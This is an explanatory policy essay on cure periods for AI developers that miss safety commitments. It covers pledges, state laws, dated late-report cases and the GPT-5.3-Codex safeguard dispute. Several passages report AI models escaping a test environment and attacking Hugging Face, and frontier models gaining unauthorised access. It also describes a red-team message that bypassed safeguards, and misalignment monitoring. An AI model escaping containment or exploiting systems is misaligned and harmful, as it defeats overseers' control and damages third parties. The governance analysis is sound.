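# Cure periods for AI developers that miss their safety commitments

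## Safety commitments, breaches and cure periods explained

A cure period is a fixed time, counted from notice of a breach, in which the party at fault can correct the breach to avoid or reduce the penalty. The idea applies to AI companies that promise to test, secure, disclose or withhold their models and then fall short. Suppose a company has promised to publish a safety report with each major model, but releases a new one without a report. A regulator, or a voluntary body that oversees the promise, could punish the company at once, do nothing, or give it, say, thirty days to publish the report and respond more severely if it misses the deadline.

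Such a promise is a safety commitment, whether voluntary or made binding by law. Most of the companies that make these commitments are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Laws usually identify them by training compute and revenue. Many of their commitments appear in a safety framework, a published document in which a developer explains how it will assess and reduce severe risks from its models. The source of the promise determines what the company in the example owes and to whom.

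### Where the duties come from

Voluntary pledges came first. In July 2023 seven US companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, accepted the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They agreed to red-team their models (deliberately attack them to find weaknesses), guard unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who find flaws, and label AI-generated images and sound. Our imaginary company has broken the sixth commitment, which calls for a report on every significant new public release, covering the safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

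That commitment applies only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier of the time, so a developer that only matched a rival could argue that it did not have to publish anything. It also sets no deadline, so a report published a month after the model's release arguably still honours it. The pledges did not settle who would hold the companies to account, as Fortune (2023) pointed out when the White House announced them.

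Sixteen companies from several countries made more specific promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The framework had to state thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to tell the public how they were doing this, except where the information would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details.

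Four more companies joined later. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with published frameworks by December 2025 in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. A breach of these conditions is harder to police than a missing report, because outsiders cannot see whether a threshold was crossed in a company's own tests.

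Three US states have since turned the framework from a promise into a legal duty. California was first, with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A large developer must publish a framework and comply with it. By the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that includes summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to a suitable authority within 24 hours. The duties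 began on 1 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the three statutes.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The replacement text, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, repeats California's framework and transparency-report duties almost word for word. It shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and adds a requirement that large developers file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's financial regulator and renew it every two years.

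Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It keeps the same template and 72-hour limit, and adds a yearly audit by an outside firm with no financial interest in the developer. Large developers must file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028. California and New York do not require an audit. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of nine frontier-AI frameworks by the think tank CSIS, reports that legislators in both states included an outside evaluator in drafts of their bills, SB 53 and RAISE, and then removed it.

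All three states leave much of a framework's content to the developer. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) explains that California trusts companies to design their own risk management because they hold much of the relevant technical expertise, and gives public bodies the means to check it. *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Because developers write their own commitments, the same conduct can be lawful at one company and a breach at another. For example, skipping outside testing before a release breaks the law only if the developer's framework promises that testing. A developer can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

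The European Union's AI Act sets duties directly. Under Article 55, the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must evaluate the model, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, whatever its own framework promises. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them followed on 2 August 2026. CSIS notes that the EU regime covers more models than any US state law and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. Companies still define some of the details themselves, because a code of practice that helps providers show they comply asks its signatories to set their own measurable tiers of risk.

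### What a cure period is and is not

People easily confuse a cure period with several other arrangements that give a company more time or spare it a penalty. The table shows how each applies to the missing safety report.

| Arrangement | When it operates | What happens to the missing report |
|---|---|---|
| Cure period | After notice of a breach | The company publishes within the set time and avoids or reduces the penalty |
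| Grace period | After a new rule starts to apply, for everyone the rule covers | No one enforces the rule yet, so the company receives no notice |
| Extension of time | Before the due date | The due date moves, and there is no breach until the new date passes |
| Settlement | After an overseer alleges a breach | Both sides bargain over terms, often including a payment, and the dispute ends |
| Waiver | Before or after a breach | The overseer gives up its right to enforce the duty, and the report may never appear |

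The year between the start of the EU's duties and the start of the Commission's enforcement powers worked as a grace period. Illinois has a similar period for companies that grow into the "large" category. They have 90 days before the audit duty applies, if those 90 days end after 1 January 2028. Because the duty does not yet apply, a company has no breach of it to cure during that time.

Ordinary deadlines also differ from cure periods. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, so a developer that reports on day ten has complied. A cure period for the same duty would start only after day 15 had passed with no report and an overseer had given notice. Some due dates are also flexible. Large developers in California must send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. New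 York has the same rule, except that the state's office must agree to the schedule.

### From detection to the developer's record

A full cure process has a fixed order, starting with detection, although none of the three state laws sets out the whole process. Anyone can see online that a transparency report is missing, but if a company never ran a safety test it promised, that information will probably have to come from employees, auditors or the company itself. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report their employer to the Attorney General with reasonable cause to believe it has broken the law. In Illinois, the auditor's yearly report must describe any material departures from the law's framework and reporting duties.

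The overseer must then decide whether the company owed a report at all. SB 53 requires a report when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, and giving outsiders a model mainly so that they can evaluate it does not count as deployment. Each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. If there was a breach, the overseer must also decide whether it is curable, meaning that late performance can still prevent or undo the harm. If the company in the example ran every test but failed to post the results, publishing them repairs most of the damage, but if it ran no tests, publishing a document is not enough to cure the breach.

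The next step is the notice of noncompliance, a formal message that names the breach and starts the cure period. It has to be specific enough for the company to know what to fix, such as "Your transparency report is missing the results of your biological-risk assessment" rather than a general complaint about poor transparency. The notice also sets the deadline, which might be a few days to supply a finished document or months to run a new round of testing.

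If the breach is more serious than a missing page, the developer responds with a remediation plan, which states in writing what it will fix, by when, and how others can check. A regulator can then do the checking itself or rely on an independent verifier, an outside organisation that examines whether a developer follows its framework or whether the framework is adequate. These are separate questions because a developer can fully follow a weak framework.

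The overseer closes the case if the repair holds up. Otherwise it moves up an escalation ladder, a set order of increasingly intrusive or costly responses. If the company has signed only a voluntary pledge, the overseer may have few responses available beyond publicizing the breach. The breach goes into the developer's record whether or not the repair holds up, and the look-back period determines how long it counts against the developer. Self-report credit lowers the penalty for a developer that promptly disclosed its own breach.

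### Why allow time, and why not

Much of the case for a cure period is that the rules are still unsettled. The White House text described safety evaluation as an open area of scientific inquiry, and the Seoul signatories expected their approaches to change. A company can misjudge in good faith whether an updated model is "substantially modified". SB 53 already excuses one kind of honest error, because its ban on misleading statements exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A cure period may also get a missing report to the public sooner, which matters more than collecting a fine. A lawsuit over the fine may continue long after a thirty-day notice would have produced the report.

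Supporters also expect cure periods to increase self-reporting, but this works only if developers that report their own breaches get better terms than those that wait to be caught. Let F be the penalty and p the chance that an overseer discovers a breach unaided. Without a cure period, a developer that reports itself faces the full penalty F, while one that stays silent faces an expected penalty of only pF. A cure period for developers that come forward removes their penalty. But if developers that get caught can use the same cure period, they avoid the penalty too, and the incentive to report disappears.

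The same arithmetic supports the main objection. Suppose releasing without the report gains the company B, perhaps because it beats a competitor to market by two weeks. With no cure period, skipping the report is profitable only if B is greater than pF. If a cure cancels the whole penalty, the expected fine for a first breach is zero, and skipping the report is profitable whenever B is above zero. The cure only requires the company to write later a report it would have had to write anyway. Damage to its reputation may still deter the company, as may a record that increases the penalty for its next breach, but the penalty for the first breach does not.

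The other objection is that some harm cannot be undone, however long the cure period. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot undo what users have already done with it. Once it has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies. Singer and colleagues note that frontier models have already found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. If a developer releases a model with abilities like these before running the safety tests it promised, a thirty-day cure period leaves the public exposed for that time, and the tests may then show that the model should never have been released.

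## What AI developers have missed and what followed

The White House set up no way to monitor the pledges it collected in 2023, so the record of how companies have kept their safety commitments comes mostly from researchers, journalists and watchdog groups. Researchers have scored companies against the wording of their promises, while journalists and watchdogs have found individual documents that companies released late or not at all. The scores cover more companies, but an overseer deciding how long a cure period should run needs dates, which only the individual cases provide.

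### Scoring companies against their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the White House text. The promise of a safety report became seven indicators, including whether a company reports its model's limitations and the results of its safety evaluations. The researchers scored the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024 on all 30 indicators, using only what each company had itself published by 31 December 2024. Two of them independently scored the resulting 480 items and agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest.

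The sixteen companies scored 53.3% on average. OpenAI came top with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that joined that September averaged 44.6%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13.3%. Companies did worst on the promise to guard unreleased model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven scoring zero. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. Even OpenAI lost points for how it reported its model's limitations and appropriate uses.

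A zero in this study means that the researchers found too little public evidence. It does not prove a breach. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company could guard its weights well without describing how, and a detailed description might help a thief. The scoring could also be generous. Companies that made no audio or image models automatically received the points for labelling AI-generated sound and pictures, which helped raise the average for that commitment to 92.2%. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

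The study also scored companies at only one point in time. A safety report published a month after a model's release earned the same points as one published on the day, so the scores cannot show how late companies were or what made them publish. They also cannot show whether the pledge changed what companies did, since a company may have planned the same work before it signed.

Safety frameworks came later, and companies wrote their own, so they could have been more exact. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The standard is demanding, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural in so young a field.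 But a company that adopted the best existing practice in each area from its rivals' frameworks would score 51%. Much of the shortfall therefore does not depend on unsolved science.

Few of the frameworks' promises are easy to enforce because of how they are worded. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and leave unclear who makes the final decision. A company that says only that it "may consider" a pause can continue development without breaking its commitment. Several frameworks measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released. Others promise to develop a safeguard without specifying what it will be. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation.

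### Eight dated cases

The table lists cases with enough public detail to place on a timeline. If a company promised to publish a report without setting a deadline, the due date is the model's release date. The list is incomplete because it includes only lapses that a company, a journalist or a watchdog made public.

| Developer and promise | Due | Delivered | Days late | What came before delivery | Consequence |
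|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: finish a scheduled round of model evaluations | Between September 2023 and October 2024 | Three days after the due date | 3 | The company's own work | Anthropic disclosed the lapse and made its policy more flexible |
| Six signatories of the Seoul commitments: publish a safety framework | February 2025 | Still missing in December 2025 | About ten months and counting | A watchdog's report, without result | None reported |
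| OpenAI: safety report for Deep Research | Release in early 2025 | Weeks after release | Exact number not reported | No trigger reported | Press criticism |
| Google: safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 (short version), late June (longer version) | 22 for the short version | Press questions by 2 April | Open letter from 60 UK lawmakers |
| OpenAI: safety report for GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025, if the promise covered this model | OpenAI planned none | No delivery | Press questions, without result | Press criticism |
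| xAI: updated safety framework | 10 May 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 102 | Watchdog and press reports in May | Press criticism |
| Google: new evaluations for an upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think | 12 February 2026, if the promise covered this update | 19 February 2026, with the report on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | Questions from a watchdog | None reported |
| OpenAI: 20% of its 2023 computing power for research on controlling superintelligent AI | July 2027 | OpenAI closed the research team in May 2024 | Not yet due | Not applicable | Public criticism from the team's departing co-leader |

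Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best-documented case. The company said that the model led common benchmarks by "meaningful margins", so the White House pledge almost certainly covered it. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later Google had still not published one, Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. Google's six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April.

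Google rejected as "inaccurate" any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments, according to Kahn and Nolan (2025) in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. It had labelled the model a "preview" and planned to publish a detailed technical report when the whole model family became generally available. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the short report "meager" because it lacked key results, such as those from attempts to trick the model into giving bioweapon instructions. He suggested that Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have finished them and decided to hold back the results until full release. Outsiders could not tell which was true. If Google had the results, it could have cured the breach by publishing them, but otherwise it would have had to finish the tests first.

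In the short report, Google also made a new promise to publish separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals, "including one coming soon". Google removed that sentence from the opening paragraph when it updated the document on 9 May. A longer report appeared in late June. The 60 British lawmakers cannot have prompted the longer report, because they signed their letter only in August, 135 days after the first report. In the letter, which Nolan (2025) describes in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, they asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish evaluations on a set timeline and to name the outside bodies that tested each model. Google replied that it was already fulfilling its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5.

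OpenAI took a different position on GPT-4.1, which it released to software developers on 14 April 2025 (Willison, 2025). It told TechCrunch that the model needed no safety report because it was "not a frontier model" (quoted in AllSides, 2025). OpenAI had a reasonable case under the text of the White House pledge, which covers only models more powerful than the industry frontier, because its own reasoning models beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. But OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, and tests of GPT-4o had found some risks below the level that would block a release. Kahn and Nolan point out that without a report, nobody outside the company could know whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level.

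xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set its own deadline and then missed it. xAI (2025) published a draft framework on 10 February 2025, when the Seoul signatories' frameworks were due. The draft applied only to future models "not currently in development", and its safety thresholds were placeholders such as "X%" with an example beside each. It promised an updated version within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed when the date passed, and Çelebi (2025) reported it on 14 May in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy* relayed a similar report from TechCrunch. The xAI framework of 20 August arrived 102 days late, or 92 days late if the three months run from a second draft, dated 20 February, in which xAI repeated the promise. In the meantime the company had released its Grok 4 model without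 a safety report, as Fortune (2025) wrote in July.

The finished framework did firmly bar xAI from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a Midas Project article, that loss of control is arguably a greater risk in a model that acts on its own. An overseer that closed the case when the framework appeared would have missed this more serious problem a week later. Safety groups have since tried to persuade investors to consider xAI's safety record. WIRED describes a letter arguing that xAI's safety problems could complicate the planned share offering of SpaceX, its parent company.

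xAI did publish a framework. Most of the sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments had not fully met them by the February 2025 deadline, according to a report The Midas Project (2025) released that month. Six were still absent from the list METR compiled in December: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

Anthropic's lapse was the smallest in the table and the only one that a company reported itself. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) gives the results of the company's first review of its own compliance. Staff finished one set of evaluations three days late and lacked clear rules on where to record changes to others. In some tests, they might have gotten slightly better performance from the model with standard techniques, and a weak test can make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic judged that none of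 this posed more than minimal risk, and said that it had used the three days to improve the evaluations. It concluded that it needed to track compliance better and build more flexibility into the policy. No outsider checked the lapses or the judgement that they were harmless.

OpenAI's computing pledge shows how hard it can be to tell whether a long-term promise has been broken. In July 2023 the company promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Less than a year later it closed the team that led this work. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team, who said that it never received anything close to the promised share and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for chips. The New Yorker later found that the team got only about 1% to 2%,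 on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. OpenAI has described the pledge as covering AI safety work in general, which would let it count other teams' computing.

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. It might have meant 5% a year, or almost nothing for three years and most of it in the fourth. In the second case, OpenAI could allocate almost nothing until 2026 and still be on schedule. A yearly minimum would have let the team show by July 2024 that OpenAI was behind, when there was still time to correct the shortfall.

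California's SB 53 has legally required frameworks and safety reports since January 2026, but disputes continue over what they require. On 12 February Google upgraded Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for harder reasoning problems, which then scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, then added that Google had run further tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report, which led Gallagher to suspect that the upgraded Deep Think had already been running on the new model. Google has not confirmed this, so the seven-day delay in the table is an allegation. Gallagher's other case from that month, a dispute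 over safeguards for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, is about how to interpret a framework rather than a late document.

### How quickly the missing work appeared

In five of the eight cases the missing work eventually appeared, if the Gemini 3.1 Pro report counts for Deep Think. In four of the five, it took between three days and a few weeks. xAI took more than three months, but it had more to do. It had to replace placeholder thresholds with real ones, while Google could write a short report about tests it said it had already run. This hints that the right length for a cure period depends on how much work remains, but there are too few cases to be confident.

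Press attention had uneven results. Google published its Gemini report 14 days after its statement to Fortune, but it may have been preparing the report anyway. OpenAI told reporters who asked about GPT-4.1 that it would not publish a report, and xAI took another 98 days to deliver after the first articles on its missed deadline. Legislators prompted none of the deliveries. No fine or other official penalty appears in the published accounts of these cases.

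A thirty-day cure period would have affected these companies differently. If a regulator had sent Google a notice on 2 April 2025, the short report would have met the deadline with 16 days to spare, and Google would have avoided a penalty even though the report left out the results that Bankston wanted. If the regulator had sent xAI a notice on 14 May, the cure period would have ended on 13 June, more than two months before the framework appeared. The regulator would first have had to decide whether OpenAI owed a report on GPT-4.1 at all.

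Missing reports are much easier to spot than skipped tests, so these cases probably make disclosure failures look more common, and easier to repair, than other kinds. The two cases in the table that concern internal work became public only because Anthropic reviewed itself in one and people familiar with OpenAI's team talked to a journalist in the other.

### Promises changed before they fell due

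A developer can also avoid a breach by rewriting a commitment before having to act on it. An overseer then has no breach to cite in a notice, and the developer has nothing to fix during a cure period. The most prominent case is Anthropic's removal of its commitment to pause.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework from September 2023, set out the safeguards required at each level of capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. PC Gamer quotes the original text, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. In October 2024 the company still called this its "core commitment". On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a third version of the policy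 without this commitment.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for its own safety work and regular risk reports with provision for external review. An appendix sets out commitments that relate to what competitors do. Some of this could make Anthropic easier to check, since an externally reviewed risk report is better evidence than a company's word. But none of it replaces the promise to stop regardless of what rivals did.

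Anthropic's main reason was competition. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. On this view, if one careful company stops alone, less careful rivals carry on and the public is no safer. The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. In an account that Gallagher quotes, he wrote that the old rules had put Anthropic under "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models did not have the capabilities in question. If a test result can halt a company's main business, the people who run and interpret the test have a strong motive to find that the model lacks those capabilities. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic gave in to this pressure. A severe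 automatic penalty for missing a commitment gives a developer a similar motive to conclude that it has committed no breach. A cure period could weaken that motive by giving the developer a chance to repair the problem first.

The blog essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely see the change as a broken commitment, and that some now consider AI companies' safety promises worthless. Gallagher recalls that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Earlier versions had always let Anthropic revise the policy, so the company did not break its own rules by changing it. But the critics have the stronger argument about what the promise was worth. Anthropic already had competitors and faced little regulation in 2023, and a pledge to pause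 is useful only if it holds when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage.

California's law would probably not have preserved the pause either. Anthropic meets SB 53's requirement with a different document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it released shortly before the law's duties began. According to Gallagher, this framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, and the detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy. If that is right, Anthropic could drop the pause without changing the document that California can enforce.

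Other developers have also loosened their commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of risks it tests for before a release. It also said it would consider releasing a model with a "critical" level of risk if a competitor had already released a similar one, according to Kahn and Nolan. Some experts praised the company for explaining its rules more clearly, but others found the changes alarming. In July 2026 reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the reviewers are well known for speaking about those dangers. The reviewers still ranked Anthropic first of nine companies, with a C+.

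Some revisions are sensible, because developers learn which tests work and which thresholds were badly chosen. Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had become weaker without clear justification, and that outsiders cannot easily tell a reasonable correction from a weakened commitment unless the company lists and explains its changes. Anthropic keeps a dated list of changes, which by 8 July 2026 had reached its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). SB 53 requires developers to publish and explain such changes, so outsiders can see when a commitment is weakened, but developers can still drop it.

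## Deciding that a commitment has been missed

A cure period starts with a notice, which an overseer can send only after working out what the developer committed to do and what the developer did. This takes minutes when a web page is missing, but it can take most of a year when a safeguard is missing, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence and wrote the commitment.

### Who can see a breach

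The developer has the most information, including test logs, internal messages and the record of who approved a release, so a self-report can reveal a skipped evaluation that nobody outside would suspect. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to investigate reported noncompliance and take "appropriate and proportional corrective action", but it sets no deadline and does not promise to tell outsiders. Self-reporting also fails when the developer has not noticed the problem. In July 2026 experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it found out only when Hugging Face told it, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

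Whistleblowers can report missed commitments that their managers would rather not disclose. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the Illinois law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who hears about a skipped test may therefore have no protection. The law also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Even protected staff may stay silent. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists fear of retaliation, high pay and confidentiality agreements among the reasons.

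An outside auditor's findings depend on how much access the company gives. With only organisation charts and board minutes, an auditor can confirm that a safety committee exists but not that staff follow its decisions. An auditor can learn much more from interviews, system logs and direct tests of the model, but this access raises the risk of leaks. Auditors also want to keep large clients, which gives them a reason to be lenient.

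Watchdog groups are good at comparing a company's promises with its public documents. In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of at least three new breaches of SB 53. OpenAI had committed to placing each new model in a risk tier for four kinds of danger in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published that May. One of the four is loss of control, meaning that people cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. The safety reports for three later releases contained no tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI made the assessments and kept them private or never made them.

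Government bodies can test a model themselves. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the UK's AI Security Institute spent about ten hours attacking its safeguards and found a single message that got round them. With up to 200 tries per request, the message got the model to give forbidden answers to about 78% of a set of hacking requests. A result like this can show that a safeguard is weak, but not whether the company followed its own procedures in building it. A regulator needs documents to establish that, and may not get them quickly even with the power to demand them. California served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in late September 2026 (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Seven weeks later, the state accused the company of stonewalling its investigations, according to Johnson's *California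 sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, the lower of the two danger levels in its Preparedness Framework. The model's safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), calls this a precaution. The model had passed the threshold on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests, so the company could not rule out that it had reached the High level.

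The framework lists the resulting duties in a table, with columns for the dangerous capability, the harm it could cause and the safeguards required. In the cybersecurity row, the safeguards column calls for protections against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The harm column describes how a model might use its hacking skills "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, to bypass OpenAI's own controls.

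The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards in its own framework. The group argued that this broke California law, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It said the safeguards are required only when a model has both High hacking ability and long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such autonomy.

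OpenAI had already set out this reading in a note in the system card. The company wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions. It also admitted that its monitoring of internal use was not good enough for the safeguards report that the framework would require, so if the duty applied, OpenAI had not met it. The monitoring ran after the fact and could not stop a harmful action in progress.

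Critics disputed that the text was unclear. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that it "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, and added that OpenAI would be in trouble even on its own reading. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out. By the same logic, it should have assumed the model had long-range autonomy unless it could rule that out too. But it had no robust test for such autonomy, and relied instead on proxies, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks, and on the judgement of its own experts.

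The other evidence on autonomy is mixed. Irregular, an outside security lab, reported in *Model Evaluation* that the model completed none of the lab's multi-stage attack scenarios and lost track of the task when early assumptions proved wrong. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of work on hard security problems. OpenAI itself wrote that the model's results in simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". None of this proves that the model could run a serious cyberattack from start to finish without direction, which is roughly how the framework defines long-range autonomy.

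The critics have the better case on the wording, because the condition appears where the framework explains the danger but not where it lists the safeguards. The framework also gives "lack of autonomous capability" as one argument OpenAI can make to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm. That suggests OpenAI should make this argument in a safeguards report rather than use it as a reason to skip the report. Still, OpenAI's reading is not absurd. The only misalignment danger described in the cybersecurity row depends on long-range autonomy, so a reader could reasonably ask what the safeguards are for when a model lacks it.

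The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. By early December 2026, ten months later, neither the office nor a court had announced a finding on the allegation. The argument over the same safeguard resumed in July, after the attack on Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* that Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, pointed out that the models responsible had worked alone for days and asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI has since announced a safeguard close to the one that was missing in February. It covers all agentic uses of the later Astra model, including in training and evaluation, with live monitoring for misalignment and a security team able to interrupt risky activity.

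On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the cyberattack. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing models without adequate safeguards. The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53, so the suit may end without a ruling on what the disputed clause meant.

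There is also some doubt about which document a regulator should read. In February the Midas Project treated OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as legally binding. In May OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to meet SB 53's requirement, and by July Fortune was describing the Preparedness Framework as voluntary. OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and says the newer document explains how its practices fit the law. A simple remedy would be to require each developer to state on its website which documents it accepts as enforceable and from what date.

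### Who should pay for unclear wording

Courts usually read an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it. They often read an unclear penalty rule in favor of the party facing the penalty, because people should not pay fines under rules they could not have understood. A safety framework has features of both, since the developer writes the text and the state enforces it with fines. The concern about fair warning is weaker here than usual, because OpenAI chose the words, could have changed them before the release, and knew more than anyone about what the model could do.

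Penalties for missed commitments could weaken the next framework a company writes. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI broke its commitments, but notes that the law would punish it for making good ones and for being honest about not meeting them. A company that fears a fine for every unclear sentence can write a shorter framework, or qualify its commitments with "may" and "as appropriate". It can also disclose less in its system cards. The Midas Project based its February case largely on information OpenAI had volunteered.

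A reasonable division makes the developer pay for the work but not the full fine. If two readings of a commitment are plausible, the stricter one should apply until the developer publicly changes the text, but an honest misreading should reduce the penalty. SB 53's good-faith exception does not provide this reduction because it covers misleading statements, not missing safeguards.

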